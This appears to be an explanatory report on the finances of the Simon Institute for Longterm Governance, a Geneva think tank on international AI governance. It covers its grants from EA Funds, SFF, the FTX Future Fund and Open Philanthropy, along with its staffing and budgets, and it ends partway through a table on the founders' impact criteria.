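# Funding and finances of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance

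## The Simon Institute and its first year of fundraising

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva, Switzerland, that works with diplomats and United Nations officials on the international governance of artificial intelligence. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it as a nonprofit in 2021. It depends on grants and donations, and many of its early funders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Those funders were slow to commit. In its first year, the institute asked EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the movement, for about $600,000 and received $46,000. Most of its income that year came from other sources, and one founder kept another job throughout.

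### From EA Geneva to the Simon Institute

Seifert and Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations, and a year later they started EA Geneva, a local effective altruism group. Seifert broke off his studies in 2016 to build the group up. Stauffer moved into complexity science and forecasting research, advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and then joined the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, a University of Geneva body that helps researchers inform policy. For about three years the two also led a working group inside EA Geneva on how policymaking works and how to improve it. The institute grew out of that working group, as Stauffer and Seifert explained in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, which they posted on 29 March 2021. They named it after Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who studied how people make decisions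 with limited mental resources.

Before the institute existed, EA Meta Fund's *March 2019* (2019) announced $18,000 for EA Geneva so that Stauffer and a colleague, Jan Pieter Snoeij, could study how policymakers set priorities and write a research agenda on improving policy. The managers of the fund, which later became the EA Infrastructure Fund, called the grant speculative and expected to learn something from it whatever the outcome. They also liked that one of the two researchers would test the ideas on contract at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. The money went to EA Geneva and does not count as the institute's income, but the same fund and the same Geneva body appear again in the institute's first-year finances.

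The founders stayed in Geneva partly because much of the UN system has its offices there and almost every government keeps a diplomatic mission. They also had a financial reason. They said foundations in the city hold $17 billion, most of it for local use and "almost impossible to access" from anywhere else. The institute raised money locally in its first year but named no Geneva foundation among its donors, so that year gives little evidence of whether being in the city helped it reach this money.

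A governing board of six oversaw the project. It included Nicolas Seidler, director of the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer worked, and Igor Linkov of the US Army Corps of Engineers. Another member, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, described the board's job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The board could close the institute, and the founders gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to show first signs of impact.

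When it launched, the institute was still waiting for official recognition of its nonprofit status, and EA Geneva took donations on its behalf. By July 2022, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an entry on the EA Forum community website, described the institute as a Swiss nonprofit.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance began by working on global catastrophic risks in general, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It based its case on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In a 2022 update on its first twelve months, the institute argued that discussing risk in general suited the UN better than campaigning on one threat such as AI, and kept the institute from looking partisan. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on a site about digital policy, dates the institute's move to AI governance to 2023.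 The first year's funders were therefore assessing a broader program than the one later donors paid for.

### Kinds of money, and what counts as income

General support is the most useful funding for an organisation like this, because the organisation can spend it on any of its work, including salaries and rent. A project grant pays for one piece of work and leaves little for anything else. Private donations are usually unrestricted too, but they are hard to predict.

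Some donations also need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives a gift and passes it on, often so that the donor can deduct it from tax. A Swiss nonprofit cannot by itself offer that deduction to an American or a German. When the institute launched, its founders expected Effektiv Spenden in Germany to act as a sponsor for at least €10,000 a year in donations, and EA Funds for at least $50,000 a year. By July 2021 EA Funds had agreed to take gifts from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* is the donation page for these gifts. EA Funds therefore had two separate roles, deciding whether to make grants to the institute and forwarding other people's gifts.

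The amount of a grant announced, the amount paid and a year's revenue can all differ. The managers of the EA Meta Fund published their March 2019 grants before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve them, had finished its checks. Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019) explained this when they reposted the list after approval. Recipients can also withdraw after a grant is approved. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues counted three such cases, worth $102,000 in total, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report on another of the EA Funds for the last part of 2021.

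Reported revenue also depends on when a grant is recorded. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* announces a later grant of $1,461,194 over two years. If the institute spread that sum evenly in its accounts, each year would show about $730,600. If it booked the whole sum on signing, all of it would appear in the first year, though the institute could spend the same amount either way. Exchange rates also affect the figures, since many of the donors give in dollars and the institute, based in Geneva, pays its bills in Swiss francs (CHF).

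### What the institute asked for and what it got

All the figures for the first year come from the institute's own 2022 update. They mix money received with agreements signed.

| Source | Outcome | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds | $46,000, from six proposals for about $600,000 | A minimal version of the institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Rejection without comment | Request for network-building |
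| Founders Pledge | No recommendation to donors | Promising, but track record too short |
| Swiss government, International Public Law Division | Agreement for CHF 50,000 | Project on governing existential risk |
| Geneva Science-Policy Interface | Agreement for CHF 30,000 | Tabletop exercise on pandemics |
| Private donors | About CHF 68,000 | Donations |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants and gets most of its money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Founders Pledge persuades entrepreneurs to promise charity part of the proceeds from selling their companies, and advises them on where to give. Its verdict mattered because a recommendation could have brought in donors the institute did not know.

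EA Funds granted about 8% of what the institute requested. This figure may slightly understate the institute's success, because its six proposals came from one very small team and could well have requested some of the same salaries twice. The result was still poor, given that the EA Infrastructure Fund, the part of EA Funds that backed the institute, approved 71% of the applications it seriously assessed between May and August 2021.

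### The fear of doing harm

The funders' main objection was that the institute had ambitious, public plans but little record of engaging carefully with policymakers. People in effective altruism speak of downside risk, which here means the risk that clumsy advocacy leaves a cause worse off than no advocacy would. If diplomats first hear about extreme risks from someone who explains them badly, they may dismiss the whole subject, and better-prepared people will later find it harder to get a hearing.

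Seifert and Stauffer had shared this fear from the beginning. They planned no public campaigns and no policy recommendations of their own, and Seifert warned in the comments on the launch post that campaigns "can easily take on a life of their own". Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft, agreed with most of this. He wrote that even people who think the dangers are too urgent for patience should first consider the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them takes it, even if most of the others think it is a mistake. Aird was a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund that same year, so people on the funding side were familiar with the worry.

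Applying as an organisation made it harder for the institute to raise money, but it needed institutional standing to be of any use at the UN. Two private individuals would have been easier to assess, because the funders did not have the capacity to vet everyone involved in an organisation. The funders also worried that an organisation, once running, would be harder to shut down if it failed.

The EA Infrastructure Fund paid for a minimal version of the institute as a trial and postponed a fuller evaluation until after March 2022, when there would be more evidence to assess. After months of talks with what it called "value-aligned funders", the institute also accepted the condition that it would not pursue any other grant above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. From September 2021 it largely stopped fundraising and had its small staff work on the programme instead. The low total for the year is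 therefore partly the result of the grant limit, and is a poor guide to what the institute could have raised from donors outside effective altruism.

A trial of this kind is a sensible response to real uncertainty, but the institute was quick to point out a drawback. A team with no spare capacity cannot react when an event goes wrong or a message is badly received, so underfunding may itself raise the risk of harm. That argument has some force, especially as the condition ruled out the quickest way to get such capacity. The institute's other defence is weaker. It reported that longtermists with experience of international policy saw no particular danger in its work, and that those who knew the UN least were the most worried. It did not name these people, and it was defending its own work.

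One commenter on the update, whom Seifert called Nuño in his reply, was not persuaded either. He concluded that EA Funds had not really trusted the founders' judgment, and he doubted that the update would settle the matter. He still thought a grant made sense as a bet with a small chance of a large payoff. Much later, he wrote that he had set the bar unfairly high and had shown too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation.

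### The missing entry in the payout reports

The EA Infrastructure Fund normally publishes its grants, often with the reasons for them, but its payout reports for 2021 name neither the institute nor either founder as a recipient. *May 2021* (EA Infrastructure Fund, 2021) lists 26 grants from the first quarter, *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists 42 more, and *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists another 68.

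The anonymous grants in these reports are too small to explain the gap. The largest was $19,500, and the two grants that the fund left out of the last report at the recipients' request totalled only $11,667. A change of policy is a more likely reason. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted in *July 2021* that public reports had become optional for anyone who received money from EA Funds. The fund could also refer applicants to private donors, who had no duty to publish anything. The institute is the only source for the $46,000 figure and for the explanation of why it was not higher.

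The fund's other decisions make that account believable. Daniel and colleagues wrote that the field of "improving institutions" needed stronger strategic foundations before it could make good use of large sums, and they gave a group in that field $25,000 to draw up a list of key institutions. They preferred to fund a first stage before a whole project. When asked for more than $100,000 to set up a new organisation, they paid $10,000 for preparatory work. They gave the makers of a documentary series $25,000 to begin, out of a planned budget of $80,000. David Manheim, who was setting up a longtermist organisation in Israel, got $5,000 for legal and accounting costs and had to look elsewhere for his operating budget.

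The fund did not rule out policy work. In the first quarter of 2021, it gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on Britain's readiness for extreme risks. That grant fits the institute's own explanation that the problem was its short record combined with its large plans.

### Geneva money and outside salaries

The two agreements and the private donations add up to CHF 148,000, more than three times the $46,000 that EA Funds granted. With that grant, the first-year total was a little over $200,000 at the exchange rates of the time, well above the $113,000 that the founders had named as their minimum for 2021. Of this total, CHF 80,000 could be used only for two specific projects.

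Both project agreements came through people close to the institute. Linkov, the board member, led the project for the Swiss government, which had proposed the collaboration through the board. The pandemic exercise drew on the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer worked and whose director sat on the board. Small organisations often find their first contracts this way, and there is nothing improper in it, but the CHF 80,000 is weaker evidence of outside demand than the same sum from strangers. It does show that the founders' network, which they had presented at the launch as one of their main assets, could bring in money.

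Even so, the income understates what the work cost, because other employers and grants paid for part of the founders' time. At the launch both men had funding until the end of 2021. Seifert had a community building grant, which pays people to run local effective altruism groups. He later gave it up to work on the institute, which he could do because Stauffer had a salary from a job outside it. In a comment under the 2022 update, Seifert wrote that he had about six months of money left and that Stauffer's pay guaranteed his financial stability after that. The same job kept Stauffer from working for the institute full time.

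A reader suggested that an individual donor promise enough money for Stauffer to quit his job, whatever the larger funders decided. Seifert answered that they were in touch with one such person, but the sum was not trivial. By then the institute had resumed applying for large grants. From February 2022, as the condition was expiring, it sent proposals to EA Funds, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It expected no major grant before the end of June, and Stauffer kept his job in the meantime.

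## The large grants from 2022 to 2026

The institute's second round of fundraising went much better than its first. By July 2022, two funders had announced awards totaling about $1.2 million, and three more grants followed in 2024 and 2025. These are the five large grants listed in public databases, and they total $3,426,194.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $820,000 | Policy work with the UN on existential risks |
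| SFF | First half of 2022 | $381,000 | Paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism USA |
| SFF | 2024 | $364,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $1,461,194 | General support over two years |
| SFF | 2025 | $400,000 | General support |

All five figures are the amounts the funders announced, which may differ from what they paid. The difference could be large for the Future Fund, because the company behind it went bankrupt the same year.

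### Two awards in the summer of 2022

In the institute's 2022 update, the founders described three possible budgets. The smallest, CHF 600,000 (about $650,000), would pay both of them to work full time for two years. The middle one, about $4.3 million, would let them build a team to work until 2025 on *Our Common Agenda*, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. The largest, $8.6 million, would add specialists in biosecurity and AI governance. The founders called the middle budget their main scenario.

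The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $381,000 for the institute, having rejected it without comment the year before. The EA Forum's entry on the institute listed the award by June 2022. The money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism USA as fiscal sponsor. Stauffer and Seifert already had such an arrangement with EA Funds for American donations, and SFF probably used the same route. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the round's total at $8.063 million, so the institute got a little under 5% of it.

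The Future Fund, which had far more to spend, launched in late February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX. The fund awarded the institute $820,000, less than 1% of its minimum target, for policy work with the UN on existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), published at the start of July, gave the fund's first public account of its grantmaking and announced a new page listing its grants. The EA Forum entry included the $820,000 that same month.

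The two awards totalled $1,201,000, almost twice the smallest budget but 28% of the middle one. In a comment under the update, one of the founders wrote that the institute had "secured around 2 years of funding" and was expanding. The comment is undated, and "secured" may include money that a funder had promised but not yet paid.

### The FTX bankruptcy

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about four months after the grant became public. No public grant record shows how much of the $820,000 the Future Fund had paid by then, whether the institute returned any of it, or whether FTX's bankruptcy estate asked for it back. The EA Forum entry describes the money as "received", but its editors wrote that in July, soon after the fund published its grants, and may have been repeating the announcement.

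By that winter, the institute had received $1.2 million from the Future Fund and SFF if the Future Fund had paid in full, but only SFF's $381,000 if the Future Fund had paid nothing. The smaller sum would cover the smallest budget for about fourteen months.

Even grants that had already been paid were not entirely safe. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, so that it has more to give creditors. US bankruptcy law lets an estate seek the return of gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, because the company got nothing of similar value in return. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all of its grants fell within that period. A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries could have had to find the same amount elsewhere. For the institute, a claim for the full $820,000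 would have been more than double what it got from SFF in 2022.

The estate had two years to take such claims to court, so the US deadline was in November 2024. It could have asked for more time, but apparently did not. After that date, a grantee was at risk in the United States only if the estate had already filed a claim against it, or if the grantee had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. A letter demanding the money did not pause the deadline. There is no public sign that either exception applied to the institute.

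Some doubt remains because the institute is Swiss, and an estate might be able to sue a foreign grantee under the law of the grantee's own country, where the deadline may be later. One recipient of FTX money in New Zealand, for example, expected to wait six years to be certain. Hiring foreign lawyers to recover one person's small grant would make little sense, but an estate would have more reason to do so for $820,000. Still, no claim against the institute is publicly known, and the remaining risk is probably small.

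The databases list no large grant to the institute in 2023. The threat of clawbacks may have made donors cautious, since an organisation could in principle use general support to repay FTX's creditors. A simpler explanation is that the institute didn't need a large grant that year, since it had said that it had money for about two years.

### How SFF arrived at $364,000

SFF publishes more than most funders about how it decides the size of a grant. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the version it used for the institute's second grant.

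The process begins with a speculation grant, which SFF can award before the full evaluation is finished. In 2024, applicants who received one were guaranteed consideration in every part of the round. The institute received a speculation grant of $20,000.

Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, then assessed the applications. Six worked in the Main Track, and two smaller tracks, for fairness and freedom, had three each. For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The first dollars usually do the most good, because they pay for an organisation's best or most urgent work. The evaluators adjust their curves as they discuss the applications.

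Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, also drew curves, showing how much he valued letting each evaluator direct an additional dollar. Software then combined the two sets of curves and simulated many ways of dividing his money among the evaluators.

An invented example shows how an evaluator uses these curves to set grants. Suppose she can direct $300,000. She scores the first dollar to organisation A at 10 and the first dollar to organisation B at 6, and each score falls by one point for every $50,000 that organisation receives. She gives the first $200,000 to A, which lowers its score to 6, the same as B's. She then splits the remaining $100,000 equally, so A receives $250,000 in total and B receives $50,000. A further dollar would score 5 at either organisation, and no other split would do better on her scores.

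SFF also created an imaginary thirteenth evaluator by averaging the real evaluators' curves with equal weight. It added this "synthetic mean" evaluator's recommendation to those of the three tracks, and Tallinn could make final changes. The Main Track recommended $344,000 of the institute's $364,000, and the synthetic mean added the other $20,000. The other two tracks recommended nothing.

SFF counts a speculation grant towards the final amount. The institute already had its $20,000, so $344,000 was left to pay. By coincidence, the split between the synthetic mean and the Main Track has the same two numbers. An applicant keeps the full speculation grant even if the final recommendation is smaller. The Effective Institutions Project, for example, had a speculation grant of $210,000 that year and a final recommendation of $145,000.

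The institute's total was the seventeenth largest on SFF's 2024 list. SFF designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are lukewarm, so a high total does not mean that most evaluators admired the institute's work. Three of the six Main Track evaluators agreed to be named: the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan. The announcement gives totals for each track but not for each evaluator, so the institute's support could have come from all six or from one or two.

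The S-process suits an organisation like the institute, which had met much caution in its first year, because one evaluator who understands the work can be enough to secure a grant. But the grant may then depend on that person, and SFF can choose different evaluators for the next round.

### The 2025 grant

The institute's grant was slightly larger the following year. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $400,000 in general support, all from the Main Track. An early speculation grant covered $30,000 of this, leaving $370,000 to pay. SFF named four of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, and none of them was among the three it had named in 2024. The other two stayed anonymous, so some of the same people may have taken part in both years. If the evaluators were mostly new, the second grant is better evidence than the first that more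 than one or two people supported the institute.

The synthetic mean recommendation was zero this time. Perhaps the average evaluator was less keen on the institute than the Main Track was, or perhaps $400,000 already covered everything the evaluators as a group thought worth funding.

None of the money depended on other donors. In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn matches what an organisation raises from others, up to a limit and by a deadline. An organisation with a $100,000 pledge at a rate of two to one would have to raise $50,000 elsewhere to collect all of it. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way got a boost in the evaluation. SFF made such pledges to 29 organisations, worth about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million it recommended, but the institute was not one of them. Its grant was therefore safer, but it could not tell other donors that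 Tallinn would add to their gifts.

SFF did not direct other donors to the institute either. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. SFF listed an organisation if its share of the extra money was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of its original request. The institute is not listed, so by SFF's rules its share must have fallen below both thresholds.

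Its absence is weak evidence of the quality of its work, since these figures measure only the value of money on top of the $400,000. They suggest that the evaluators saw little need for SFF to give much more. The evaluators were more generous to some organisations in related fields. The Future Society, which also works on AI governance, had a recommendation of $336,000 and would have received another $160,000 if SFF had had $15 million more to spend.

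In both years SFF named the institute itself as the receiving charity, so the grants no longer needed an American intermediary. SFF warned each time that some recommendations might never become grants if the paperwork proved too difficult, but nothing suggests that this happened to the institute.

The institute's grants from SFF have stayed about the same size while SFF has grown. SFF distributed about $18 million in its two 2022 rounds and expected to distribute almost $35 million in the 2025 round. The institute's share fell from about 2% to a little over 1%.

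### Open Philanthropy's two-year grant

The largest grant came from Open Philanthropy. It provided roughly $730,600 a year in general support, about as much each year as SFF's 2024 and 2025 grants combined. The institute could plan two years ahead without reapplying in between.

The same grant appears in the database of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Anyone adding up the institute's income from grant databases could easily count this grant twice, which would raise the five-grant total to almost $4.9 million.

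In its grant record, Open Philanthropy described the institute as a think tank that reduces global catastrophic risks through cooperation between governments. In the Good Ventures record, the institute works on international cooperation over frontier AI (the most advanced AI systems). Both records list the grant under Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI. Two years earlier, the institute had still preferred to work on risk in general. Its largest donor now supported it as an AI organisation, although the grant did not restrict it to AI.

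### How much depends on two funders

Open Philanthropy provided 43% of the $3.43 million, SFF 33% and the Future Fund 24%. These shares understate how much the institute now depends on the other two funders, because the Future Fund no longer exists. Without the Future Fund's money, the total is about $2.61 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 56% and SFF 44%. Open Philanthropy's share of the 2024 and 2025 grants alone is 66%.

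The two remaining funders both have close ties to effective altruism and a strong interest in the risks of AI, so a change of opinion in those circles could affect both at once. Each also gets most of its money from a single source, Good Ventures in one case and Tallinn in the other.

The percentages would be lower if the total included everything the institute has raised. It leaves out the first year's small grants, project agreements and private donations, as well as all later private gifts, which the institute still seeks, for example through its page on the donation site Every.org. If the institute had raised another $500,000 from sources outside the five grants, Open Philanthropy's share would drop only from 43% to 37%. Bringing the share down to 30% would take about $1.4 million in other income.

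Money from governments or Swiss foundations would do more to reduce the dependence, because those donors have different interests. The databases show no large grant from either after the first year, but they may be incomplete, since many foundations do not publish their grants. The best place to look for missing donors is the institute's own record of everything it has raised, which is linked from the EA Forum's current page on the institute.

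Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from 2024 runs out in 2026, and the databases list no new one from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Without a new grant, the institute will have to replace about $730,600 a year. Two more grants the size of SFF's in 2025 would just cover that.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may give again, but it is unlikely to fill the whole gap. It expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million across its 2026 rounds and planned to announce the results in the autumn. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* set aside $10 million to $20 million of this for the Main Track, which has provided nearly all of the institute's SFF money since 2024. The databases do not yet list a 2026 grant to the institute.

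## Budget, staff and programmes

How hard it would be to replace Open Philanthropy's money depends on how much the institute spends, but little about its spending is public. No annual report or accounts for 2022 to 2025 have come to light, so its revenue, spending, reserves and cost breakdown for those years are unknown, as is whether anyone audited its books. The founders' budgets, their review of the first year and a series of job adverts suggest that about ten people worked at the institute in mid-2026, and that the known grants would probably not quite pay for them all.

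### Income and bookkeeping

In its 2022 update, the Simon Institute reported that it had received about CHF 144,000 (about $156,000) in its first twelve months. The grants, agreements and donations listed in the update add up to roughly CHF 190,000. The founders did not explain the difference of about CHF 46,000, but it is close to the CHF 50,000 that the Swiss government had agreed to pay, so perhaps most of that money had not yet arrived. They gave no total for spending but offered to share their budgets for the coming years on request.

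By 2025 the institute had more formal bookkeeping. Its job advert *Operations Specialist / Manager* (2025) lists duties that include sending the leadership monthly financial reports, working with the institute's fiduciary (the Swiss name for an outside firm that handles a client's accounts) and dealing with banks about investments. The institute may therefore hold some money it does not need immediately, which would be natural for an organisation with a two-year grant.

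The advert does not mention an audit, and the law may not require one. A Swiss association, a common legal form for small nonprofits, needs a full audit only if it exceeds two of three limits: CHF 10 million in assets, CHF 20 million in revenue and 50 full-time staff. The institute is almost certainly below all three. A foundation would face stricter rules.

Some donors have probably seen more information than the public has. In 2022 the Simon Institute wanted a new employee to write monthly updates for "select partners". Its *Communications Lead* advert from the winter of 2025–26 lists annual reports and donor updates among the tasks.

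### From two founders to about ten people

In early 2022 Seifert was the only person working full time for the institute, and his salary was guaranteed only until June. Stauffer gave it at most 60% of a full-time week on top of his university job, bringing his total workload to about 140% of full time. Together, the two founders made up at most 1.6 full-time equivalents. One contractor joined them in March.

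The institute began its first hiring round that autumn, after winning the two large awards. In September it advertised for a director of analysis (*Director of Analysis*, 2022). It was also looking for an operations associate, and expected to hire three or four people in all by the end of the year. They would work in the Maison de la Paix, in Geneva's international district. With the founders, the team would then have five or six people. The founders thought this was about as large as it could get at first, because they expected to have to reorganise after hiring three to five people.

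No staff numbers for 2023, 2024 or 2025 were found. In 2026, a job summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* put the team at about ten people. AI wrote the summary, so the number could be wrong, but the institute still called itself a small team the previous winter.

The lowest salary range in the adverts is for the *Executive Assistant to the Co-CEOs*, a role the Simon Institute advertised in early 2025 along with the operations job.

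| Post | Advertised | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Executive assistant | Early 2025 | CHF 85,000–109,000 |
| Operations specialist or manager | Early 2025 | CHF 96,000–122,000 |
| Communications lead | Winter 2025–26 | CHF 90,000–140,000 |
| Operations and systems specialist | Mid-2026 | CHF 104,017–137,200 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the salary range for an operations specialist rose by 8% at the bottom and 12% at the top. The 2026 job includes more work on computer systems than the 2025 one.

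Benefits add to these costs. Under the 2025 terms, each employee gets 35 days of holiday, CHF 2,500 a year for professional development and up to CHF 600 for wellbeing. For ten people, the two allowances cost at most CHF 31,000 a year. Parental leave can cost far more, because the institute offers up to six months of maternity leave on full pay, and a parent can then work 80% for full pay until the child is a year old. In a team of ten, one six-month absence reduces the year's working time by 5%.

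The four posts in the table are not enough to tell whether the institute spends most of its money on administration. All are support jobs, but the institute may find its researchers through personal contacts, and its support staff also do programme work. The 2022 operations associate, for example, was to spend 40% of their time on operations and 30% on events. The communications lead would spend about 60% of their time writing and editing, including blog posts and grant applications. Because fundraising is part of several jobs, its cost would be hard to isolate even with full accounts.

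The institute may be planning to grow further. Another notice on the Effective Altruism board, with a deadline in August 2026, offers CHF 118,000 to 175,000 for a chief of staff at a Geneva think tank on frontier AI governance. The notice does not name the employer, but the description fits the institute. If the employer is the institute, it was looking for a senior manager in the year its largest grant was due to run out.

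### What the founders expected to spend

The founders' budgets are the best guide to the cost of each employee. The founders set out two budgets in 2021 and three in 2022 to estimate the institute's room for more funding (the additional money it could use well).

| Budget | Amount | What it would pay for | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, lower | $113,000 | About one person until the end of 2022 | About $113,000 |
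| 2021, upper | About $2 million | About seven people for two years | About $143,000 |
| 2022, minimal | CHF 600,000 ($650,000) | Both founders for two years | CHF 150,000 ($162,500) |
| 2022, main | CHF 4 million ($4.3 million) | A team working until 2025 | Team size not given |
| 2022, ambitious | CHF 8 million ($8.6 million) | Teams for biosecurity and AI governance | Team size not given |

The upper budget of 2021 would fund fourteen person-years (one person working full time for a year) at $143,000 each. The lower budget is less per person-year because it only kept the institute going as it was. Stauffer and Seifert intended any further money for hiring sooner, office space, events, travel and a reserve, so the $143,000 covers much more than a salary.

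The 2022 figure is about 14% higher in dollars but still looks modest beside the salaries the institute later advertised. The midpoint of the 2025 salary range for an operations specialist is CHF 109,000, which would leave CHF 41,000 of the CHF 150,000 for social insurance, rent, travel, events and all other costs.

At CHF 150,000 per person per year, the main budget of 2022 would have paid for almost 27 person-years. Counting from mid-2022, that would have supported ten or eleven people if "until 2025" meant the start of that year, or seven or eight if it meant the end. The founders were therefore asking for enough money to fund a team about as large as the one they had in 2026.

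The institute reached its goals later and with less money than planned. In 2021 it hoped to hire up to five people within a year, but by the following spring it had one contractor. Between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, funders announced large grants worth about $3.03 million, or 70% of the main budget. Without the FTX Future Fund's award, which may not have been paid in full, the share is 51%. Part of Open Philanthropy's grant was also for work in 2025 and 2026, by which time the main budget would have ended or nearly ended.

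In the ambitious budget of 2022, a specialist team on AI governance was an optional extra. A year later AI became the institute's only focus, although the five large grants up to 2025 total only 40% of that budget. The institute could afford the change because it narrowed its other work instead of adding an AI team to it.

### Three programmes without public budgets

The institute now trains diplomats and civil servants, brings technical experts together with policymakers, and does research on international AI governance. No budget is known for any of the three. The 2021 plan also had three parts, called policy support, field-building and research.

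Training has changed the least. It continues what the founders called policy support, which meant helping officials make decisions when they face too much information, conflicting aims and a small chance of disaster. They began with a tabletop exercise on pandemics, in which participants talk through an imaginary outbreak. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface funded it with CHF 30,000, which would cover about ten weeks of one person's time at the 2022 rate. The exercise was hard to run because it took three hours of diplomats' time and many of them would have needed security clearance to take part. The founders concluded that they should hold their training where diplomats already met.

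The Simon Institute's current programme, according to Digital Watch, includes a three-part briefing series for governments' missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, demonstrations of AI systems, and workshops for diplomats negotiating the UN's new bodies on AI. Staff time and travel are probably the main expenses. The institute can repeat a course at little extra cost, but it has to keep updating the material because AI changes quickly.

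The institute has replaced field-building with exchange between experts and policymakers. In 2021 its founders wanted to build a community in Geneva of researchers and international officials who shared their concern for the long-term future. The institute now wants to connect governments and UN bodies with AI researchers and companies. Its communications lead would write up trips and events, and it considers Mandarin a particularly useful language for the job. This suggests that the institute spends money on regular travel and contact with China.

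In November 2021 the institute hosted a dinner in Geneva for senior diplomats and biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. The dinner cost between $6,000 and $7,000, including staff time, which is about half of what the founders expected one employee to cost per month. Small events can therefore cost little compared with salaries, though one dinner is not enough to judge the cost of the whole programme.

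The institute's research has departed furthest from the plan. In 2022 the founders wrote that research would not be their main focus, and that they would build an in-house research team only if they found a highly qualified leader and received more than twice their room for more funding, or over $8 million. Within months they advertised for a director of analysis, though they never came close to that sum in public grants. The institute has since done what Digital Watch calls in-depth research on the design of international AI institutions.

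The founders may have seen a difference between academic research and analysis for policymakers. They had submitted three papers for peer review in their first year and found that an editor and experienced researchers would have saved them a lot of time. But the institute's role had also changed. At first it relied on outside experts for ideas and made no policy recommendations of its own, but by 2025 it was recommending how the UN should set up its scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance. That work requires expensive staff who know the details well enough to defend them to negotiators.

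Even with full accounts, it would be difficult to say what each programme costs. A workshop for negotiators is training, but it also draws on the institute's research and brings in experts, so the figure for each programme would depend on how staff recorded their hours. Partners may also pay some of the costs. The founders planned from the start to run their training with other organisations, including the UN's training institute and the Swiss mission.

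### How many people the grants can pay for

The known grants can only be compared with likely staff costs, because no revenue figures are available for 2024 or 2025. The table splits Open Philanthropy's grant evenly over its two years and adds one SFF grant to each year. These yearly totals are illustrative, because the institute may have received or spent the money on a different schedule.

| | First year | Second year |
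|---|---|---|
| Half of Open Philanthropy's grant | $730,597 | $730,597 |
| SFF grant | $364,000 (2024) | $400,000 (2025) |
| Total | $1,094,597 | $1,130,597 |
| People this pays for at $143,000 each | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| People this pays for at $162,500 each | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The grants for the two years total $2.23 million, slightly more than the upper budget of 2021. That budget was for seven people, and the grants would pay for about seven or eight.

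At the same rates, a team of ten would cost $1.43 million to $1.63 million a year, which is $300,000 to $500,000 more than the second year's grants. The institute could have covered the difference from reserves, private donations or grants missing from the databases. The actual cost may also be lower, if some of the ten work part time or the institute spends less per person than the founders expected.

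The exchange rate could widen the gap for an organisation that receives dollars and pays salaries in francs. The 2022 budgets used a rate of about $1.08 per franc. At $1.25 per franc, CHF 150,000 would be $187,500, and the second year's grants would pay for only six people.

Open Philanthropy's share alone pays for between four and five people at the founders' rates, or about half of a team of ten.

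## What the funded work achieved

The grants paid for a small team that mainly writes reports, runs events and training, and gives advice. UN records confirm some of this work, especially a 2023 report on hazards that could lead to a global catastrophe. There is much less evidence that governments made different decisions because of the institute, and most claims of such influence come from the institute itself. In 2021 its founders promised a review by the board, but no such review has been found.

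### The founders' own test

Stauffer and Seifert named five criteria and planned to collect evidence through surveys and case studies for the board's 24-month review in mid-March 2023. By spring 2022, when the institute published its first-year update, it had some evidence on each criterion.

| Criterion | Evidence from the institute by spring 2022 |
|---|---|
| Policymakers use insights and tools from its training | The UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy invited it to run tabletop exercises |
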